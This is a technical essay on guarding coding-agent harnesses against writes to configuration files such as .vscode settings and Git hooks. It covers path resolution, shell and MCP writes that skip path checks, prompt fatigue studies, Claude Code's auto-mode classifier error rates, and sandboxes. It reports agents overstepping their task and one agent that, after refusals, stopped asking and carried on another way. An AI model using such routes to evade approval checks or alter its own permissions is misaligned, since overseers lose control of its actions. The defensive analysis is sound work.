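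A thorough harness needs to check the path the agent requested, the location it resolves to, and the locations the protected files resolve to. If it checked only where the requested path resolves, it would miss a write to `.vscode/settings.json` whenever that file is a symbolic link to an unprotected location.

Hard links are harder to detect than symbolic links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so resolving the path doesn't reveal it. A harness can detect one by comparing the identity numbers that the file system gives to files.

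### The file checked must be the file written

Suppose the harness resolves a path correctly, finds it protected and asks the user, who answers ten minutes later. In the meantime, a build script replaces one of the folders in the path with a link. The path in the prompt has not changed, but it now leads to a file the user has not approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

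Delaying the work until the user answers, as Zed now does, prevents early writes but leaves more time between the check and the write. The harness should therefore resolve the path again just before it saves.

Claude Code applies the same idea to the rest of a tool call. According to Anthropic, if a hook changes the call after a reviewer on Anthropic's server has examined it, Claude Code can deny the call because the verdict applied to the old version. When the user switches permission modes during a review, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have requested it.

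The following steps, done in order, guard against the gaps described so far. `resolve` means following links and normalising the result. The harness has already resolved its list of protected paths in the same way.

```
on a write call:
    targets = every path the call would create, change, move or delete,
              including the contents of any folder it moves or deletes

    for each target:
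        real = resolve(target)
        # if part of the path is missing, resolve the nearest existing
        # folder and add the missing names back

        if a deny rule matches target or real:
            refuse the call
        if target or real is protected, or real is outside the workspace:
            ask = true

    if ask:
        show target and real, then wait
        stop unless the user approves

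    resolve every target again
    if any result has changed: start again from the top
    write to the resolved paths, and refuse any new link
```

A harmless write goes through without a prompt. Suppose the workspace is `/home/ana/shop`, where `docs/latest` links to `docs/v2`. The agent wants to create `docs/latest/guide/intro.md`, but the `guide` folder doesn't exist yet.

1. The call has one target, `docs/latest/guide/intro.md`.
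2. The nearest existing folder is `docs/latest`, which resolves to `/home/ana/shop/docs/v2`. With the missing names added back, the real path is `/home/ana/shop/docs/v2/guide/intro.md`.
3. No deny rule matches either path. Neither is protected, and the real path is inside the workspace, so the harness does not ask.
4. The harness resolves the target again and gets the same result. It creates the `guide` folder and saves the file.

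If `docs/latest` had been a link to `.vscode`, the agent's request would have looked the same, but the harness would have asked for approval at step 3.

The pseudocode simplifies two things. Deleting or renaming a link affects the link, not the file it points to, so for those calls the harness should follow links only in the parent folders. There is also a very short gap between the second `resolve` and the write. On Unix-like systems, the harness can close this gap by opening the parent folder once, then creating the file relative to that open folder and refusing links.

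### Writes that bypass the edit tool

Every fix described so far applies only to the harness's own file tools. A shell command, script, or MCP server can change `.vscode/tasks.json` without using those tools. This is the largest gap, because the harness may have no path to check.

To work out which files a shell command will write, the harness has only the command's text. VS Code attempts this with an experimental setting, `chat.tools.terminal.blockDetectedFileWrites`. By default, according to VS Code, the setting requires approval for writes detected outside the workspace. But `.vscode/tasks.json` and `.git/hooks` are inside the workspace, so a detected write to either may not itself trigger a prompt. The separate rules for terminal commands may still trigger one, unless the user or VS Code has already approved the command.

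VS Code calls automatic approval in the terminal a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and gives several reasons:

- The parsers for PowerShell and for bash, a common Unix shell, may not identify every part of a compound command.
- VS Code parses commands for two other shells, zsh and fish, as if they were bash, so it can miss differences in syntax.
- Detection of file writes is limited, and an obfuscated command can evade it.

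The point about zsh affects many people, since it is the standard shell on macOS.

Better parsing of a shell command would not always reveal which files it writes. The command `npm run build` contains no file path, and what it writes depends on the project's build script and whatever that script calls. VS Code lets a user approve `npm run build` as a prefix, which also covers the same command with other arguments. If the agent later edits the build script, that approval still covers whatever the new version writes.

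In Copilot sessions, VS Code can approve commands that it classifies as read-only, or that run in a sandbox, before it checks the user's terminal rules. A command that the user has set to require approval may therefore run without a prompt.

Claude Code extends its path checks to some shell commands. In `acceptEdits` mode, it automatically approves a few common file commands, such as `mv`, `cp` and `sed`, but only for paths inside the working directories and after the symlink check. It asks for approval when it cannot determine how PowerShell will read an argument, such as one that contains an apostrophe. A check like this should ask when the result is uncertain, although doing so causes some unnecessary prompts.

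Claude Code checks `rm` and `rmdir` commands, including those inside nested commands and short scripts, for attempts to delete important folders. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands, and that a missed command gets no special handling. Other commands can delete the same folders without triggering the check. When a feature called Code Mode is on, the agent can also run shell commands in forms that the user's rules do not match.

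This kind of detection is still useful for catching mistakes. An agent that carelessly overwrites a settings file will probably use a plain command, which the harness has a good chance of recognising. But an attacker can choose a command that the parser misreads. The 1975 paper drew the same distinction, noting that safeguards against mistakes have little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass them.

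A harness has even less information about file writes made through MCP tools. The developer of an MCP server decides what arguments its tools accept, and the server writes files in its own process. The harness may be unable to identify which argument is a path, or which folder the server resolves relative paths from. VS Code's terminal sandbox does not cover these tools either.

The practical control in VS Code is to require approval for the whole tool. If a user sets a tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`, VS Code asks for approval every time and does not offer to approve later calls automatically. For a tool that writes files, this means VS Code asks even when the file is trivial. Approving all of a server's tools at once is riskier, because the user may not notice that one of them writes files.

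To cover all these writes, a harness needs limits that the operating system enforces, such as a sandbox that makes the protected paths read-only.

### Tests for a path check

Saltzer and Schroeder described security as a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because doing so requires anticipating every possible threat. Tests cannot prove that a path check is complete, but they can catch mistakes that other developers have already made.

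The tests below need a disposable project with harmless content, such as a task file with no tasks. The harness should be in a mode that saves ordinary edits without requesting approval, and each test should start in a fresh session so that an earlier approval does not hide a gap. An ordinary edit to a source file is a useful control, because a harness that requests approval for every write would pass every test. The developer should repeat the tests on each operating system the product supports.

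Many products will probably fail part of the last test unless they also use a sandbox.

| Test | What the agent attempts | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Create a protected file that the project does not have | The harness asks, and no file appears before the answer |
| Edit | Change an existing protected file | The harness asks, even if an allow rule covers all edits |
| Rename | Move an ordinary file to a protected path, then move a protected file elsewhere | The harness asks both times |
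| Copy | Copy a file to a protected path, then copy a folder that contains one | The harness asks both times |
| Delete | Delete a protected file, then a folder that contains one | The harness asks both times |
| Link | Write through an ordinary-looking link to a protected file, then write directly to the target of a protected file that is itself a link | The harness asks both times and shows where the link leads |
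| Letter case | Request a protected path with different capitals | The harness asks wherever the file system treats both spellings as one file |
| Missing parent folder | Create a protected file inside folders that do not exist yet | The harness asks, and creates no folders before the answer |
| Second tool | Make the same edit with every other file tool, a shell command, a script and an MCP tool | The harness asks before the write, or the operating system blocks it |

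## What approval by a person or a model can establish

A harness can pass all of these tests and still let a harmful write through, because the path check only produces a question. A person or a model then has to answer it. A person's approval is informed if that person:

- sees the real path, with any links followed, and the exact change
- understands which program will act on the change and what it will do
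- knows when that will happen
- can refuse before the change takes effect

A prompt that shows a diff before the save can meet the first and last conditions. The middle two are harder to meet because they depend on how the editor or Git will use the file, which may not be clear from its text.

### A one-line settings change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear up the warnings in a PHP project. Some minutes later, the agent proposes this edit to `.vscode/settings.json`:

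```
- "php.validate.executablePath": "/usr/bin/php"
+ "php.validate.executablePath": "tools/php"
```

The diff is accurate and complete, but it shows only that one path has replaced another. It doesn't show that VS Code will run whatever program is at the new path, perhaps the next time the developer saves a PHP file. It also doesn't show that the program will have the same access to the machine as she does, or that the agent created `tools/php` four minutes ago. The file may well be harmless, since some projects use a small script like this to run PHP inside a container, but a developer who sees only the diff would be approving the program without knowing what it does.

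A better warning would add the missing facts:

```
The agent wants to change the program that VS Code runs to check PHP files.

Suppose an agent asks to edit `/home/ana/shop/.vscode/settings.json` so that VS Code checks PHP files with `/home/ana/shop/tools/php`, a file the agent created four minutes earlier, instead of `/usr/bin/php`. If the user approves the edit, VS Code will run the new program the next time it checks a PHP file, possibly on the next save. The program will have the user's full access, and VS Code will not ask again before running it. Undoing the edit restores the old setting but cannot reverse what the program has already done.

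[ Keep the old program ]   [ Read tools/php ]   [ Change it this once ]
```

The harness could assemble most of this without a model. It carried out the agent's earlier calls, so it has a record of where `tools/php` came from. VS Code already marks the workspace settings that it ignores in untrusted folders, and the harness could use those marks to identify the settings that need the longer warning. The timing is less certain because it depends on extensions and the user's preferences. If the harness can't determine the timing, it should include that in the warning.

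*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar report for shell commands, in which the approver is a model that reads a short account of a command's actual effects. In one test case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, but the tool also overwrote a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The report included a diff of the overwritten file, which gave the approver a reason to block the command. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace, and the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without a report.

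A trial run would reveal less about the PHP setting, because saving the file has no effect until VS Code acts on it. The harness needs information in advance about what each setting does.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants considered what could go wrong and whether they could undo it, and the researchers suggest that approval prompts should state whether a rollback is possible. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the developer refuses the PHP edit, the harness should also stop the agent from making the same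 edit through a shell command.

### How closely people read prompts

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is likely, though a plan also contains much more to disagree with than a routine command. A more direct test is to insert a permission prompt for a dangerous action and count how many people refuse it.

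Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

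The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than developers at work. The prompts also showed shell commands, not file edits. People can often tell that a command is dangerous by reading it, but they can't tell that from the PHP setting, so they might do even worse with settings files. The company that ran the study also sells the alternative to manual approval. Still, the gap between 13.6% and careful review is too large for these limits to explain easily.

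People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and the session was short. The plain descriptions and the short session probably both helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much.

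Surveys of practitioners give lower estimates of careless approval than Anthropic's test does, as expected from self-reports. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. Only 31.8% said they check which file a request names, although the path is often the best clue that a write needs attention.

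*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, and 43% among those who knew of neither.

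Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without careful review, including changes to deployment, infrastructure and production configuration. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused the more careful review, but the finding is consistent with the case for showing both the change and its consequence. Neither survey used a random sample.

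### Two hundred writes in one session

Suppose an agent makes 200 writes in a session, three of them to protected paths, and one of those three is harmful. Suppose also that the user spends 15 seconds reading each approval prompt. With these illustrative numbers, a harness that asks about every write interrupts the user 200 times and takes 50 minutes of reading, while one that asks only about protected paths interrupts three times and takes 45 seconds.

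Now the vendor adds `package.json` and `AGENTS.md` to the list, and the agent makes 12 harmless edits to them. The user sees 15 prompts, 12 of them false alarms.

The table uses rates from Anthropic's testers for the chance that the user refuses the harmful write. It assumes that this chance is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest, and that the harmful write is equally likely to come at any point.

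| Rule | Prompts | Prompts about the three protected writes | Reading time | Chance of refusing the harmful write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every write | 200 | 1.5% | 50 minutes | 8% |
| Ask for protected paths | 3 | 100% | 45 seconds | 17% |
| Ask for the longer list | 15 | 20% | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 17% |

Asking less often saves nearly all of the reading time and doubles the chance that the user refuses the harmful write. But even with three prompts, the user would approve it five times out of six. A short list of protected paths gives the user time to read each prompt carefully, but the warning still has to include a reason to refuse.

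The table probably makes the longer list look better than it is, because Anthropic measured the decline only within a session. A developer with four such sessions a day would see 60 prompts, 48 of them false alarms, and any habit this creates is unlikely to reset with each session.

Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts alone make people more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group, who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the results don't support assuming that a developer who gets three prompts a session will stay alert because prompts are rare.

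### What one approval covers

An approval prompt often offers more options than yes and no. VS Code lets Copilot users allow a file edit once, for the session, or always, and it handles read and edit approvals separately. How long an edit approval lasts matters when the agent returns to the same file. The table assumes that the developer has approved the PHP edit and that no other rule applies.

| The developer's answer | The agent changes the path again in this session | The agent changes it in a later session | The agent rewrites `tools/php` |
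|---|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Asks | Asks | Saves |
| Allow in this session | Saves | Asks | Saves |
| Always allow | Saves | Saves | Saves |

Session and permanent approvals cover whatever the agent later writes to the file. This is reasonable for a source file, but for a settings file or a hook it amounts to taking the file off the protected list for that long.

The last column shows a problem that affects even people who always choose Allow once. After the approved write, the setting points to `tools/php`, a program inside the project. That path is not protected, so whatever the approval's scope, the agent can change what VS Code runs without touching `settings.json` again. The harness could protect the program as soon as a protected setting points to it, as Claude Code does with the file behind a linked settings file. The user could also refuse any setting that points to a program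 the agent can edit.

Saved approvals are easy to forget. In VS Code, the command Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations clears all of them. A remote session keeps its own list, so a developer who works on two machines may have given different answers on each.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people also approve out of fatigue or deadline pressure. If a product stops asking about `settings.json` after ten approvals, it may be relying on approvals of prompts that the user never read.

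When Claude Code asks for approval of a shell command in Manual mode, the prompt can include an even broader option, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", according to Anthropic's documentation. Choosing it approves the command and leaves most later approval decisions in the session to a model.

### What Claude Code's classifier sees

In auto mode, the model reviewer is a classifier that decides whether to allow or block proposed actions. Anthropic's engineering article describes two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

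The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only ones such as file searches) and the contents of `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because injected text usually arrives in them. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions in Anthropic's tests.

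Before some destructive commands, Claude Code also sends the classifier information about whether the Git repository has uncommitted work that could be lost. This description covers review requests sent by Claude Code itself, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now reviews the actions as part of the main model's requests.

For the PHP edit, the classifier would see the request to clear up warnings, the call that created `tools/php` with its full contents, and the proposed setting. That is more than the developer sees in the diff. But if the file had come with the project, the classifier would not see its contents. It also couldn't tell whether the agent proposed the change on its own or took it from a web page. Anthropic accepts this loss of information to protect against injected text.

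The classifier's instructions are to judge an action's real effect and whether the user authorised it. The user's request authorises what it states, and the agent's own choices count as unauthorised. The default rules block changes to the agent's own permission settings, along with more than twenty other kinds of action. To allow a blocked action, the user has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and this permission normally covers one action.

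A user can also tell the agent in conversation to leave `.vscode` alone, and the classifier will enforce that. But Claude Code shortens the transcript in long sessions, and the instruction no longer applies if that message is removed, while a deny rule still does.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If an action needs a verdict and the server returns none, Claude Code denies the action, which is the right choice for a check that may fail.

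### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's engineering article reports two kinds of error on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent went too far | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

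The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17%, based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise overwriting its history.

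The same mistake is easy to make with configuration writes. The developer asked the agent to deal with PHP warnings, and changing the program that produces them is one way to do that.

The figures come from an earlier version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier with artificial cases, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's fixes. No published figure covers writes to protected paths separately.

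Independent results are much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. According to Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that it should have stopped. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so this figure does not describe ordinary use. Anthropic's 17% likewise does not describe ambiguous requests.

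Part of the failure came from file edits that the classifier never reviewed. Machine Heart reports that these made up 93 (36.8%) of the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode was designed on the assumption that danger would come through the shell, but the agents used any tool that worked. Claude Code now sends writes to protected paths to the classifier. Other edits inside the project still skip review, which is a good reason to keep the list of protected paths complete.

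Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, points out that the classifier is not available separately from Claude Code and that Anthropic has not released its source. The study therefore had to test auto mode inside the product. Auto mode allowed every call the study tried when the instruction to make the call was in the user's own message. A classifier that looks for the user's consent should often behave this way, but it offers little protection to a user who pastes in instructions without reading them. However, Anthropic's August announcement describes a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier is designed never to approve.

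### VS Code sends the doubtful cases back to the user

Under VS Code's Assisted permissions, the user decides on any call that the reviewing model does not approve, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode the reviewing model's objection normally blocks the action. VS Code's guide warns that the model can make mistakes but gives no error rates. Codex has a similar preset, Auto-Review, which sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer.

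Returning doubtful calls to the user respects the user's authority and makes a wrong objection cheap to correct. It also means that a correct objection can fail at the last step. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people shows how much this could matter, because auto mode judged the same commands as the testers. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the verdicts differed, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

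| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode stopped 937 of the commands, or 89%. If it had instead shown those 937 to the same testers as ordinary approval prompts, and they had answered as before, they would have refused only 137. Auto mode and the testers together would then have stopped 13% of all the commands, no better than the testers alone.

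Yan's second group closely resembled a setup in which prompts appear because a model objected. The model correctly flagged all seven overreach actions for every participant, and participants still approved 46% of them. The prompts used the same wording as in the other groups, so they did not explain the objection. People probably pay more attention to a prompt when a model's objection triggered it, particularly if the prompt explains the objection, so a product that shows the reason might do better. It should probably also make refusal the default button.

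### Letting a model answer by default

Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, so a model often decides where the harness used to ask a person. Anthropic's case for this is strong when the model is compared with how people actually behave. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands and did worse after seeing many prompts, while the classifier's miss rate stayed flat.

Many users had also stopped relying on approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and almost half of the active command-line users had written rules that allowed some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules permitted any command, or any program in a language such as Python. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside, so it adds a check on commands that these users had allowed to run without one.

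Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because people may choose different modes for different work, the sample contains only flagged sessions, and a model graded the sessions.

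The main objection is that nearly all of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic or from firms it hired. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, wrote that he would love to believe the results but wanted "more independent confirmation". No attack on auto mode succeeded in the August injection trial, but Ji and colleagues, working independently, got very different results for ambiguous requests. An attacker who finds a write that the classifier misses can also try it on every user of the product, whereas human reviewers, even when tired, at least make different mistakes from one another.

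Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. When Anthropic launched the mode, it also warned that the classifier could allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the classifier had too little information about the environment.

Approval by a person and approval by a classifier also differ in who makes the decision, which error rates don't measure. The argument for protecting configuration writes assumes that the user wanted to be asked before the agent ran commands or gained permissions. A user who approves a write, even carelessly, has made that decision, whereas a classifier can only estimate what the user would have said. A user who never changed the default may not know that a classifier is making this estimate.

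The model is probably the better reviewer for the hundreds of ordinary commands in a long session. Protected writes are rare enough that a person can read each one, but adding an ordinary prompt would achieve little, since the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. None of these studies tried the more promising arrangement, in which a person sees about three warnings a session, each with an explanation of what will run.

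Claude Code users can partly achieve this by adding ask rules for `.git`, `.vscode` and `.claude`, which force a prompt even in auto mode. The prompt will show them the change, but they will have to work out for themselves what the change will cause to run.

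## Restrictions that do not depend on a prompt

A warning does little if the user approves the write without reading it, but some restrictions work regardless. A harness can ignore permission settings in files the agent can write to, or limit each task to the write access it needs. The operating system can refuse a write outright, and a file system can hold writes back until the user accepts them.

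### Permission settings that a project file cannot change

In Rehberger's Copilot case, one line in a workspace file turned off every approval prompt. The fix was to ask the user before the agent changed that line. Another fix is to have the harness read the setting only from the user's personal settings or an administrator's policy, so that a change to the project file has no effect.

According to Anthropic, a project's settings files can't select Claude Code's two most permissive modes, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`, as the starting mode. If a project file specifies bypass mode, a terminal session starts in Manual instead. Cloud sessions also ignore bypass mode in settings files, so a repository can't start one with permission prompts turned off.

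The other modes take effect when set in a project file, and the project's setting overrides the user's personal one. A repository can therefore switch a user who prefers Manual to `acceptEdits`, although writes to protected paths still trigger a prompt in that mode.

Under a literal reading of the rule for `auto`, a project could move a user from Manual to auto mode with a value that Claude Code ignores. When a project file specifies `auto`, Claude Code falls back to its built-in default, even if the user has chosen a different mode in their personal settings, and in terminal sessions that default is auto mode. Another passage on the same page describes such a session starting in Manual, so only a test would show what happens. A user can avoid the problem by choosing the mode with the `--permission-mode` flag, which takes priority over every settings file.

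As a general rule, a project should be able to tighten the user's restrictions but not loosen them. Claude Code's sandbox mostly follows this rule. Any settings file can add to the list of credential files that sandboxed commands may not read, and no other file can remove what it adds. Projects can't turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. Until version 2.1.285, however, a project could re-enable retries outside the sandbox even if the user had disabled them in their personal settings. A project can still list commands to run outside the sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has locked this setting. Those commands remain subject to the normal permission rules.

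VS Code's guide to approvals doesn't specify whether a project's `.vscode/settings.json` can still set `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`, which turns off approval in every workspace. That scope would be odd for a value stored in one project, and VS Code shows a warning the first time someone turns the setting on. This suggests that a project can't set it, or at least not silently. According to the guide, local Copilot sessions receive the user's personal rules for terminal commands and web addresses, but not the rules in workspace settings.

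None of this is conclusive. A developer can test the installed version by adding the setting to a disposable project and seeing whether the agent still requests approval for a harmless command that normally needs it.

Restricting settings in this way causes little inconvenience. A team can't use its repository to give everyone a permissive mode, so each developer has to choose one or an administrator has to set it. OpenAI uses an administrator's file to limit its own staff to two Codex modes, `read-only` and `workspace-write`, both of which keep the sandbox on.

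But this approach can't protect files that name commands, because VS Code has to read a project's tasks from the project. It also works only if the agent can't change the user's personal settings. Anthropic warns that if the sandbox's file restrictions are off, a command could rewrite `~/.claude/settings.json` to gain more access on the next run. Claude Code reads a few of its riskiest switches only from the environment the user starts it in. Shell start-up files such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc` can set that environment, which is another reason to protect them.

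### Making configuration paths read-only

Rules on the harness's file tools don't control what a shell command writes, and this gap has caused damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues, in *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules for the built-in tools did not extend to the shell. These reports can't show how often this happens, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

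A sandbox restricts where shell commands can write. The harness starts each command with a set of folders the command may write to. If the command, or any program it starts, tries to change a file elsewhere, the operating system refuses. Obfuscating the command does not bypass this restriction, because the check applies to the write itself.

The sandboxes of Claude Code, VS Code and Codex differ in what they cover:

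| | Claude Code | VS Code with Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Off | Off; still in preview, and experimental on Windows | On |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the processes they start | The same, plus MCP and language servers if configured | Commands the model requests, including those that edit files |
| Read-only configuration in the workspace | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.mcp.json`, most of Claude Code's own configuration, shell start-up files, and `hooks` and `config` inside `.git` | None listed | `.git` and `.codex` |
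| Network access for commands | Only to approved hosts | Open | Off |

Claude Code's sandbox protects the most configuration files. Anthropic protects them because a command that could edit them could give itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox also prevents a command from turning the project folder into a "bare" Git repository, which has no separate `.git` folder. In a bare repository, Git would look for configuration and hooks at the top level of the project folder, where a rule for `.git` doesn't apply.

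Users can't exempt any of these paths individually. They can only turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

Anthropic's description of the sandbox doesn't mention `.husky` or `.devcontainer`, although both are on Claude Code's list for file tools. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most shell commands run without a prompt, even in Manual mode, so a path missing from the sandbox's list may have no protection from them. A team that keeps its Git hooks in `.husky` should therefore add the folder to the sandbox's `denyWrite` setting.

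Codex protects fewer paths, but protects them by default. OpenAI made `.codex` read-only in pull request #8088, *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, to prepare for letting repositories carry Codex configuration. OpenAI was right to protect the folder before its contents could affect anything. A test confirms that writes to `.codex/config.toml` and `.git/hooks/pre-commit` from inside the sandbox fail. At first, the rule applied only on macOS, in projects where the folder already existed. Codex's Linux sandbox now also blocks writes to protected paths that don't exist yet.

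The VS Code documentation gives SSH keys and shell configuration as examples of what the sandbox protects, but lists no configuration folders inside the workspace. A sandboxed command can probably write to `.vscode/tasks.json`, then, unless the user restricts that path. The documentation recommends running `/sandbox policy` in a Copilot session to see which restrictions apply.

Read-only folders interfere with some ordinary work. `git commit` has to write to `.git`, so it fails by default in Codex, which must then ask for permission, as OpenAI noted in an earlier change, *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root*. Claude Code avoids this by protecting only `hooks` and `config` inside `.git`. But `git merge` or `git checkout` can fail in Claude Code's sandbox if it has to replace a file in a protected folder such as `.vscode`.

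Both products let a blocked command run again outside the sandbox, which can reintroduce the approval prompt. In Claude Code, the user decides whether to allow the retry in Manual mode, the classifier decides in auto mode, and no approval is needed in bypass mode. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule written to avoid prompts can let a command run outside the sandbox without the user noticing. A strict setting turns retries off.

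A sandbox may also fail to start. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without one, as it always does on native Windows. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. The Copilot app's sandboxed shell fails by default if the operating system can't enforce the restrictions, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

The sandbox also doesn't restrict programs that act on the files later. Zed warns that its sandbox doesn't affect the editor's Git client or the language servers that check and complete code as the user types.

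A user can run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which also restricts its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. At the project root, the runtime blocks writes to `.git/hooks`, `.mcp.json`, shell start-up files and several other paths without any configuration. The editor still runs outside the sandbox.

### Holding writes back until the user commits them

A staging file system shows the agent its changes but keeps them out of the real files until the user commits them. Zhong and colleagues built one for Linux called YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", the informal name for running an agent without approvals.

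Suppose an agent working through YoloFS adds an automatic task to `.vscode/tasks.json`:

1. YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes only the copy.
2. It records that the path now leads to the copy for the agent, and adds the change to a journal.
3. Commands the agent runs see the new version. An editor outside YoloFS still sees the old one, so opening the folder does not start the task.
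4. The user inspects the differences and commits or discards them. Only a commit changes the real file.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every operation, so the agent can go back to an earlier state if it notices a mistake. Going back doesn't erase the journal, so the user can still see what the agent tried. Staging can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS has path rules that can make a file read-only, deny access to it, hide it, or require the user's approval first.

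Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice damage once it could see which files had changed. They built 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines of code, each with a routine command that had a hidden destructive effect. For example, one linter deleted source files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with YoloFS, noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

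Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11, because its sandbox blocked each command and Codex then requested permission to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers point out that a user who couldn't see the command's effects would probably approve.

The three changes that Claude accepted are the most relevant to protected paths. In one, a setup script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults. In another, a repair tool reset two configuration files. These were the only two tasks in which the damage was mainly to configuration, and Claude judged both changes to be a normal part of the job. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agent is better at noticing deleted source code than unwanted settings.

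A second test measured how often YoloFS interrupts people. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, such as copying or deleting, inside the project, outside it, or through a symbolic link.

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

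YoloFS did not prompt for approval of operations inside the project, since the user could review those before committing them. The test program approved every request automatically and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the results measure how often each system prompts and don't show whether people answer well. The tasks were also much simpler than real software work.

YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary Linux file system in tests that built and edited the Linux kernel. Committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. The larger drawback is probably the change to the developer's routine. To try out the agent's changes, developers have to run the application inside YoloFS or commit the changes first.

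Staging works only if the program that would act on the file is outside the session. An editor running inside YoloFS would read the new `tasks.json` immediately. If the agent writes a Git hook and then runs `git commit`, Git will run the staged hook. YoloFS would stage the hook's file changes but would not block any network requests it makes. An agent built into an editor would therefore need some separation from the editor's own features.

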